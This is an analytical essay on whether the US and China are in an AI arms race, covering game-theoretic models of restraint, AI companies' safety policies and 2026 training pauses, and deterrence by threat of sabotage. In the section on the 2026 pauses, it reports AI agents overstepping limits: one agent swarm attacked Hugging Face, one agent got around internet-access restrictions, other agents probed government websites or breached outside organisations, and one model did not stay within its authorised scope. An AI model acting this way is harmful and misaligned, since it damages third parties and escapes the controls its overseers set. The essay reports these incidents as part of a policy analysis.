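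The arguments from conflict and from loss of control would worry any government. The argument about concentrated power applies less widely, because an authoritarian leader, or some of the officials who would run a democratic project, may not object to having more power at home. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues point out that their model gives each country a single set of interests, although real policy comes from many people with different ones.

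A January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, gives a bleaker answer, using the same term as Tan, the "suicide region". In its account, Washington and Beijing could both understand that AGI was unsafe and still race, because they would see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a probable catastrophe. Because this is a claim about what governments value, a better estimate of the risk would not refute it.

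Suppose defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so that the loser gets −100 instead of 0. A state that holds back alone now gets −100 whether or not catastrophe occurs. A state in a two-sided race gets −100*p* on average, so it should race against a racing rival unless catastrophe is certain. There is no longer a range of risk in which restraint is always best. The prisoner's dilemma still ends at *p* = 0.4, however, because a state cannot lose to a restrained rival. Above that level, mutual restraint remains possible however much a state dreads defeat, but it requires more trust. At *p* = 0.45, a state must now be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, compared with 50 per cent before.

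The Lowy essay is right that fear of defeat can make states race despite a serious risk, but its main weakness is that this doesn't show they would race against a rival they knew was holding back. Katzke and Futerman are right that mutual restraint could be better for both states. The main weakness in their position is that they start by assuming a decisive military advantage, which means restraint requires more trust.

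A government may also not believe that the risk is high. Suppose *p* is really 0.45 in the original game, and one state knows this while the other thinks it is 0.2. The state that underestimates the risk sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The better-informed state would have held back if the other had too, but now it does better by racing, which gives it −17.5 instead of −22.5. Both end up far below the 60 they could have had, although only one misjudged the danger.

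## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

The United States and China compete over AI in at least three ways. Their companies try to build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Their armed forces try to use AI in weapons, intelligence and command. Both countries also want AI in everyday use across the economy. Much of the disagreement over the phrase "AI arms race" arises because people have different contests in mind, so it makes sense to apply the tests of reaction, military purpose and pace to each one separately.

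### What American leaders say

Evidence for a race is easiest to find in what Americans say about it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Washington was treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August 2026 favoured actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

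All of these speakers define success by where the United States stands relative to China, which is the kind of evidence the reaction test requires. But the commission could only make recommendations, and politicians and executives have other reasons to invoke a foreign rival. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Someone who wanted light regulation anyway would make the same argument. What governments spend money on or give up is better evidence than these statements.

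### Chip controls and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American companies lose revenue under these rules, so the policy is not just rhetoric. China responded in July 2023 by announcing that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

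China has also tried harder to do without American chips. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology who testified to a House committee in April 2026, described the country as "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is moving its software to Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the 2022 controls, but they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips they might otherwise have avoided.

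Export controls are the clearest case of action and reaction between the two governments, but they make for an unusual arms race. Each side has responded mostly by restricting the other's supplies and replacing what it can no longer buy, and much less by building more AI than it had planned. The controls are also partly self-defeating, because they slow the rival now but encourage it to become independent later.

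American policy has not moved in one direction either. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because some people who want to win the race also dislike the controls. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies calls the race "America's to lose" and expects heavy-handed attempts to slow China to backfire. A government that shared this view might allow chip sales while still trying to win the race.

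More recently, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has delayed its releases as a result. Judging by its record, the US government seems to want to stay ahead, but its commitment is unsettled and it faces competing lobbies.

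### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months.

Stanford HAI concluded in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The report uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. In February 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points. In March 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points (1,503 to 1,464).

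Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

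| Measure | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, from Stanford HAI | February 2025 | 5 points (0.4%) |
| Arena votes, from Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Government tests of one model, from CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |

The 2.7 per cent figure means very little, because the zero on a chess-style scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent with no change in the voting. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

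Arena also measures what people like in a conversation. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters will split fairly evenly, even if one is much better at research mathematics or long programming tasks. Stanford HAI adds that developers can test variants on the site and learn from its data, so a high score may partly reflect adaptation to Arena. Epoch's index uses formal tests, several of which are difficult, so it captures more of the difference between the top models.

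A difference in scores is also hard to convert into months. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to compare a trailing model with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all of them. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, and a Gemini model from March had scored 144.0. The gap is therefore about five months if measured from o3 and six if measured from the Gemini model. The scores themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.0.

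How American and Chinese models rank also depends on when they are compared. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released several new models. In a later comparison in Tom's Hardware, the leading American model scored 65 points on the same index and the leading Chinese model 47, partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method. The article also reported an estimate that the gap could reach nine months.

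Tests that compare models on hard tasks point to an American lead of roughly six to nine months. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to it. If the accusation is right, China's pace of progress depends partly on American models continuing to improve.

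### Whether China is trying to get there first

A small gap does not show that China is racing, since a company can follow closely for purely commercial reasons. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also find that China, "at any rate in public", is not obviously talking or acting as though it intends to reach superintelligence before the United States.

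Other observers of Chinese policy agree. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, repeats an account that most delegates to the 2024 session of China's parliament regarded AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. Chan grants that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but finds policymakers and most of the industry more interested in making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting them into physical machines.

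In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that China's 2017 national AI plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $190 billion in his conversion) for the value of the AI industry by 2030. A commercial forecaster already expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by then. Lovely concludes that Beijing was planning for normal industrial growth. That is a fair reading of the 2017 plan, but the plan predates large language models in anything like their present form, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

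The case that the two countries are racing is stronger than critics sometimes allow. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, conceded in its *AGI Memo* (2025) that the United States had the better models, but judged the Chinese system "more organized to pursue AGI in terms of national ambition, adoption, and infrastructure". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) points to the "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued that August, which tied frontier models to industrial modernisation with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The paper describes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies mobilising together, and argues that Beijing treats AGI and practical adoption as goals that support each other. If so, China's interest in adoption doesn't show that it lacks interest in AGI.

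China may also be approaching AGI by routes that the usual comparisons miss. William Hannas, a Georgetown specialist on Chinese technology, told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large language models, including approaches modelled on the brain. His estimate is too rough to rely on heavily, because he based it on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents, and nobody outside the government knows the totals. Still, if China is partly pursuing other approaches, a seven-month gap in language models would not fully measure its progress towards AGI.

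The chip shortage is the biggest obstacle to interpreting Chinese behaviour. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the banks of linked processors that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Chan attributes China's interest in efficiency partly to its limited access to computing power and capital. A country that did not want to race would emphasise efficient models and practical uses, but so might one that badly wanted to race and could not get the chips. The two would behave differently if the shortage eased, so what Chinese companies do with any large new supply of processors will be more informative than further policy documents.

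For now, the evidence fits Rendall and colleagues' careful wording. China wants powerful AI and an independent supply of chips, and some of its companies want AGI, but nobody has produced good public evidence of a crash programme to build it first.

### How talk of a race could start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Some of these actors probably believe the story. Others, on this account, may be inflating the threat, and technology companies do much of the lobbying. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign danger.

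Talk of an arms race risks creating one through the kind of spiral that Jervis described. Chinese officials who had other priorities could see the United States openly seeking dominance, decide that they must not come second, and expand their own AI effort. Americans would then cite that expansion as proof that they had been right.

There are two good objections to this argument. First, an interested party can still be right, and an AI company's desire for subsidies is not evidence of what Beijing plans to do. Second, the two countries were military rivals over Taiwan and other issues before anyone worried about superintelligence, so American strategists did not need a technology lobby to make them suspicious. Still, the response to chip controls supports part of the argument, because Washington's fear of Chinese AI has already sped up a Chinese effort that Washington did not want.

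### The case for keeping an American lead

Many people who want AI development to slow down also want the United States to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took this position in a September 2026 essay. He wants companies to pace the development of frontier models, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed more, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a phrase Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

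How long American companies could slow down out of caution before losing their lead depends a good deal on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, which is disputed. For example, if American companies were seven months ahead and both countries normally advanced at the same speed, a complete American pause would use up the lead in seven months. If American companies instead advanced at half speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last fourteen months. If Chinese developers also slowed by a quarter because they had less to learn from American models, it would last twenty-eight.

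Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious version of the argument in 2024. He thought a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not start a preventive war while falling behind, and that later either China would accept American terms or the United States would defeat it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be safe.

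These criticisms damage Aschenbrenner's plan more than Amodei's. Amodei's argument holds even if China would not surrender and is not racing now. People who think Beijing probably has other priorities but could change its mind can still want a lead as insurance, because an American slowdown would give Beijing a good opportunity to change course. That is the best reason to want a lead, and the evidence about current Chinese policy does not refute it.

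A lead in AI may not last as long as those seeking it expect. In a review of research on nuclear history, Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, thinks even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas. Ord expects such leaks to keep rivals close behind and leave very little time for safety work at the end.

No one has said how large a lead over China the United States needs. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and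 striking examples for typical ones. If the goal is a lead as large as possible, a government can never say it has reached it. The measures that widen the lead also look hostile from Beijing. The case for a lead would be much more convincing if its supporters said how large it would have to be before they would use it to slow down.

### Military AI

In a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made one of the best-known arguments against the arms-race label. He raised the usual objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, and added that military spending on it was too small for an arms race, which normally involves unusually fast growth in arms. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon would spend about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, under 1 per cent of its budget. He still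 worried that armed forces that believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing, and that faster machines on one side would push the other to take humans out of decisions.

Spending has grown since then. In June 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. That is more than twice the 2020 figure, but it covers different things, including the drones themselves, and is still only a little over 1 per cent of the defence request. Chinese figures are much harder to find because Beijing does not publish a military AI budget. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated from procurement records that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts, so the two countries' totals cannot be compared.

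The evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other is better than the evidence on spending. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Chinese government had written in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and its strategists have followed American work on military AI closely. But every army has also seen what drones can do in Ukraine, so some of what looks like the two countries reacting to each other is a response to that war.

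The rivals will also find it hard to tell how they are doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. A satellite image, for example, cannot show how well the software in a command centre works. Each side has to guess, and military planners are expected to guess pessimistically.

### Adoption, and how a lead becomes power

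Commerce explains most of what both countries do in the contest over everyday use. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to figures from Stanford's index reported by crypto.news (2026). The comparison overstates the American lead because it leaves out state money, which funds much of China's AI effort. But it also shows how little of the American effort depends on the federal government. American companies would be spending heavily to compete for customers even if China had no AI industry.

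China's AI+ plan is mainly about putting AI to use. It calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China also leads in industrial robot installations, as crypto.news notes. A rival's success in adopting AI is not a threat in the way that a new missile is. For example, Americans are no less safe if Chinese hospitals use AI to read scans faster.

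If Jeffrey Ding is right, adoption matters to power in the long run, often more than invention does. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS in August 2026, asks how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. This is a better starting point than assuming that whoever builds AGI first wins, because a government needs more than a better model before it can use AI against anyone. It needs enough processors to run many copies. Its agencies have to buy the system, connect it to their data and change how they work. Factories have to produce whatever the AI designs. Rendall and colleagues cite Scharre and the political scientist James Fearon, who both think that procurement and production would slow down even brilliant ideas.

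A country can develop an AI capability first and still be slower to put it to military use. Suppose that one country reaches a new level of AI seven months before its rival, but its armed forces take five years to put it to use and the rival's take three. The rival would field the capability 43 months after the first country's breakthrough and the first country after 60, leaving the first country behind for almost a year and a half.

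The example would fail if the lead grew fast enough. Intelligence recursion might also speed up manufacturing and military planning, and a seven-month lead might then be worth more than any advantage in adoption. Processors would then matter a great deal, and the United States has about five times as many as China, measured by performance. People who think such a jump is likely have good reason to focus on frontier models. If they are wrong, Kahl better describes the contest as one in which the two countries are not even converging on the same path to leadership. CNAS analysts similarly wrote of "dramatically different strategies" in *Sharper* in September 2026. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* goes further and warns that Washington has misdiagnosed the competition by copying the races for the bomb and for space.

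### A verdict on each contest

| | Reacting to each other | Military purpose | Faster because of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | Strongly on chips, weakly on models | Mixed | Probably a little |
| **Military AI** | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, from a low base |
| **Adoption** | Weakly | Mostly no | Little sign of it |

The contest over frontier models is a technology race, mainly between companies, and not yet an arms race between states. American companies would be moving almost as fast without China, and the Chinese government has not clearly entered a race to superintelligence. The term "arms race" would fit if either government took control of its leading laboratories, hid their work as it hides weapons research, or paid for duplicate projects to save time.

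The competition between the United States and China in military AI can reasonably be called an arms race, though it is early and fairly small. Each country is building AI for plainly military purposes with the other in mind. Scharre's objection about the scale of spending still has merit. Better Chinese figures could show whether China's spending is growing unusually fast.

AI adoption is ordinary economic competition with some strategic consequences. Calling it an arms race would encourage governments to treat a rival's productive hospitals and factories as threats, and there is no good evidence that they are.

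## Whether competition has weakened safety decisions

The race in frontier AI is mostly between companies, so if rivals trade safety for speed, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, the companies' decisions should show it. Those decisions are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done in 2026 without competitors, and their executives have investors, regulators and possible recruits in mind when they explain their decisions. A company that wants to weaken a promise can blame its rivals, and one that has had an embarrassing accident can present its fixes as caution. As with governments, what companies give up is better evidence than what they say. So is the difference between the limits they follow on their own and the limits they want the law to impose on everyone.

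### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include that commitment.

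Anthropic blamed a collective action problem for its decision to drop its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected competition to do.

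The new policy has a table that lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. At the lowest threshold, for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. At the highest threshold, for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it recommends that developers show that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish a report that an outsider reviews. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI that advanced. The gap between what Anthropic will promise alone and what it recommends is therefore widest where the danger is greatest,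 as a race model would predict.

Rivalry also makes some safeguards more expensive, because each company has to protect its model weights from the others. Under the recommendations, companies inside a credible common safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

The change looks less drastic in practice than on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to match competitors' measures if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic also kept a conditional form of the old commitment. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The appendix on competitors remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). According to Anthropic's log of changes, in April the company authorized its Long-Term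 Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

Competition was not the only motive. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly by arguing that some old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. They also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other companies did not.

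The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by changing the policy. He also described a worry that if Anthropic cannot make such a commitment, nobody else will see why they should. In a stag hunt, where restraint depends on trust, losing that trust could do real damage. The policy change is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, though it does not show that Anthropic's existing safeguards got worse.

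### China as a reason not to regulate

The Trump administration has used a similar argument about a different rival. Rendall and colleagues noted that it cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it opposes AI regulation. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. But his administration had issued an executive order on pre-release review of AI models that June, so it has not treated competition as a reason to ignore regulation altogether.

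People who fear China support different policies. Amodei shares the fear but thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Officials who agree with him about the threat but reject the precautions must have another reason, such as a lower estimate of the danger from AI or a general dislike of regulation.

### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always outweigh safety. Several leading companies voluntarily stopped work in 2026, most of them just after an accident of their own.

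In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

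The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

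Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though ETV Bharat reported that he also implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

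Anthropic made its next delay without an accident to prompt it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, while smaller research projects continued. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters make it harder to steal weights and trade secrets, so some of this work would make commercial sense even for a company that cared little about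 safety.

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from these safety decisions. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, and its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and announced two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But companies spend months preparing such models, so Google and Anthropic would probably have released most of them anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day its own delay was announced, so investors evidently did not think the delay a disaster, though a single day's price reflects other news too.

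Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The delay looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its speed but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

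The pauses show that companies can stop despite competition, but they are compatible with race models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which companies hold back once the risk is high enough. When an agent breaks into another company, its developer's estimate of the risk rises, and so do its legal costs. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way, because it followed no incident and came nine months after the company had dropped its promise to pause. The company was evidently still willing to pause without the promise.

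### Why a company might want a rule for everyone

Companies that fear falling behind can also ask for rules that bind their rivals. The campaign for such rules got its name from a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown in 2023 made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

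Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is difficult partly because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so Amodei wants government support for it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time.

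A company might refuse to delay alone and still welcome a rule that makes everyone delay. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a delay is worth $2 billion to a company because it makes a disastrous failure less likely. If the company delays alone, it loses $3 billion in business, mostly to rivals, and ends up $1 billion worse off. If everyone delays, customers have nowhere else to go, so it loses only $500 million and ends up $1.5 billion better off. The company can therefore sincerely want the rule, for selfish reasons, while it continues to race.

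On 30 November, OpenAI similarly said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In a passage of its post quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, it said shared standards would stop more cautious developers from being at a "competitive disadvantage". It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with proof that they can still monitor a model's behaviour. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

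Public support for slowing down has gone further than firm commitments. In September Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes his promise to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. The quoted promise was unconditional, but it did not commit him to slowing down. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right."

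The White House accord of 29 September brought in more companies, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord may help companies learn what their rivals are doing, but a company that would lose business by delaying alone still has no guarantee that the others will delay too.

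Competition has already hindered the checks that a stronger agreement would need. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi writes that companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property. METR's November report shows that partial access can still be useful, since it drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff.

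### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Leading companies may also have a self-interested reason to ask for regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam has a commercial interest of his own, but the danger he describes is real. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, so it could easily pay for audits that might stop a smaller company from reaching the frontier. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that set out the company's proposal, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

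But some of what Amodei wants would hurt Anthropic. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Amodei proposes a waiting period before companies can use new models in AI research. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, it would slow the leading companies most, because those behind them could keep using their own models. The suspicion that Amodei's proposals protect Anthropic therefore fits mandatory audits better than the waiting period. It would be stronger if the eventual law gave companies immunity in return for compliance.

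Companies raising money also have an interest in sounding responsible. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* contrasts the companies' calls to pace AI development with the large sums they seek from investors to build more capable systems. This conflict is a reason to discount what they say about their motives, but it does not show that the rules they propose are bad.

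### Restraint alone and restraint together

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) provides some unusually direct evidence of how competition affects caution. It proposes a speed limit on AI that helps to build its own successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable ones. Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore between 16 and 23 per cent of the one he would impose on everyone. Anthropic volunteered both numbers, and the difference between them is in the direction that race models predict. Part of the difference may be temporary, because Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step.

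The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Fourteen days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540.

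Some of the people who made these models think the companies have already compromised on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned about a race to self-improving superintelligence. They are more credible than executives in one respect, because they gave up jobs at a leading company to raise these concerns. Their complaints don't show how much of the underinvestment comes from competition and how much from colleagues who think the risk is low.

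Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. Zvi has asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would not, competition is a better explanation for how fast Anthropic is building these systems than for why it is building them at all.

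## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

A government that fears a foreign AI project can't restrain it through its own laws or its companies' voluntary pauses. The best-known proposal for restraining such a project is to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

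### What MAIM proposes

If one state builds superintelligence before anyone else and keeps control of it, that state could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone. Other states are in danger either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, add that even the state's allies would have reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

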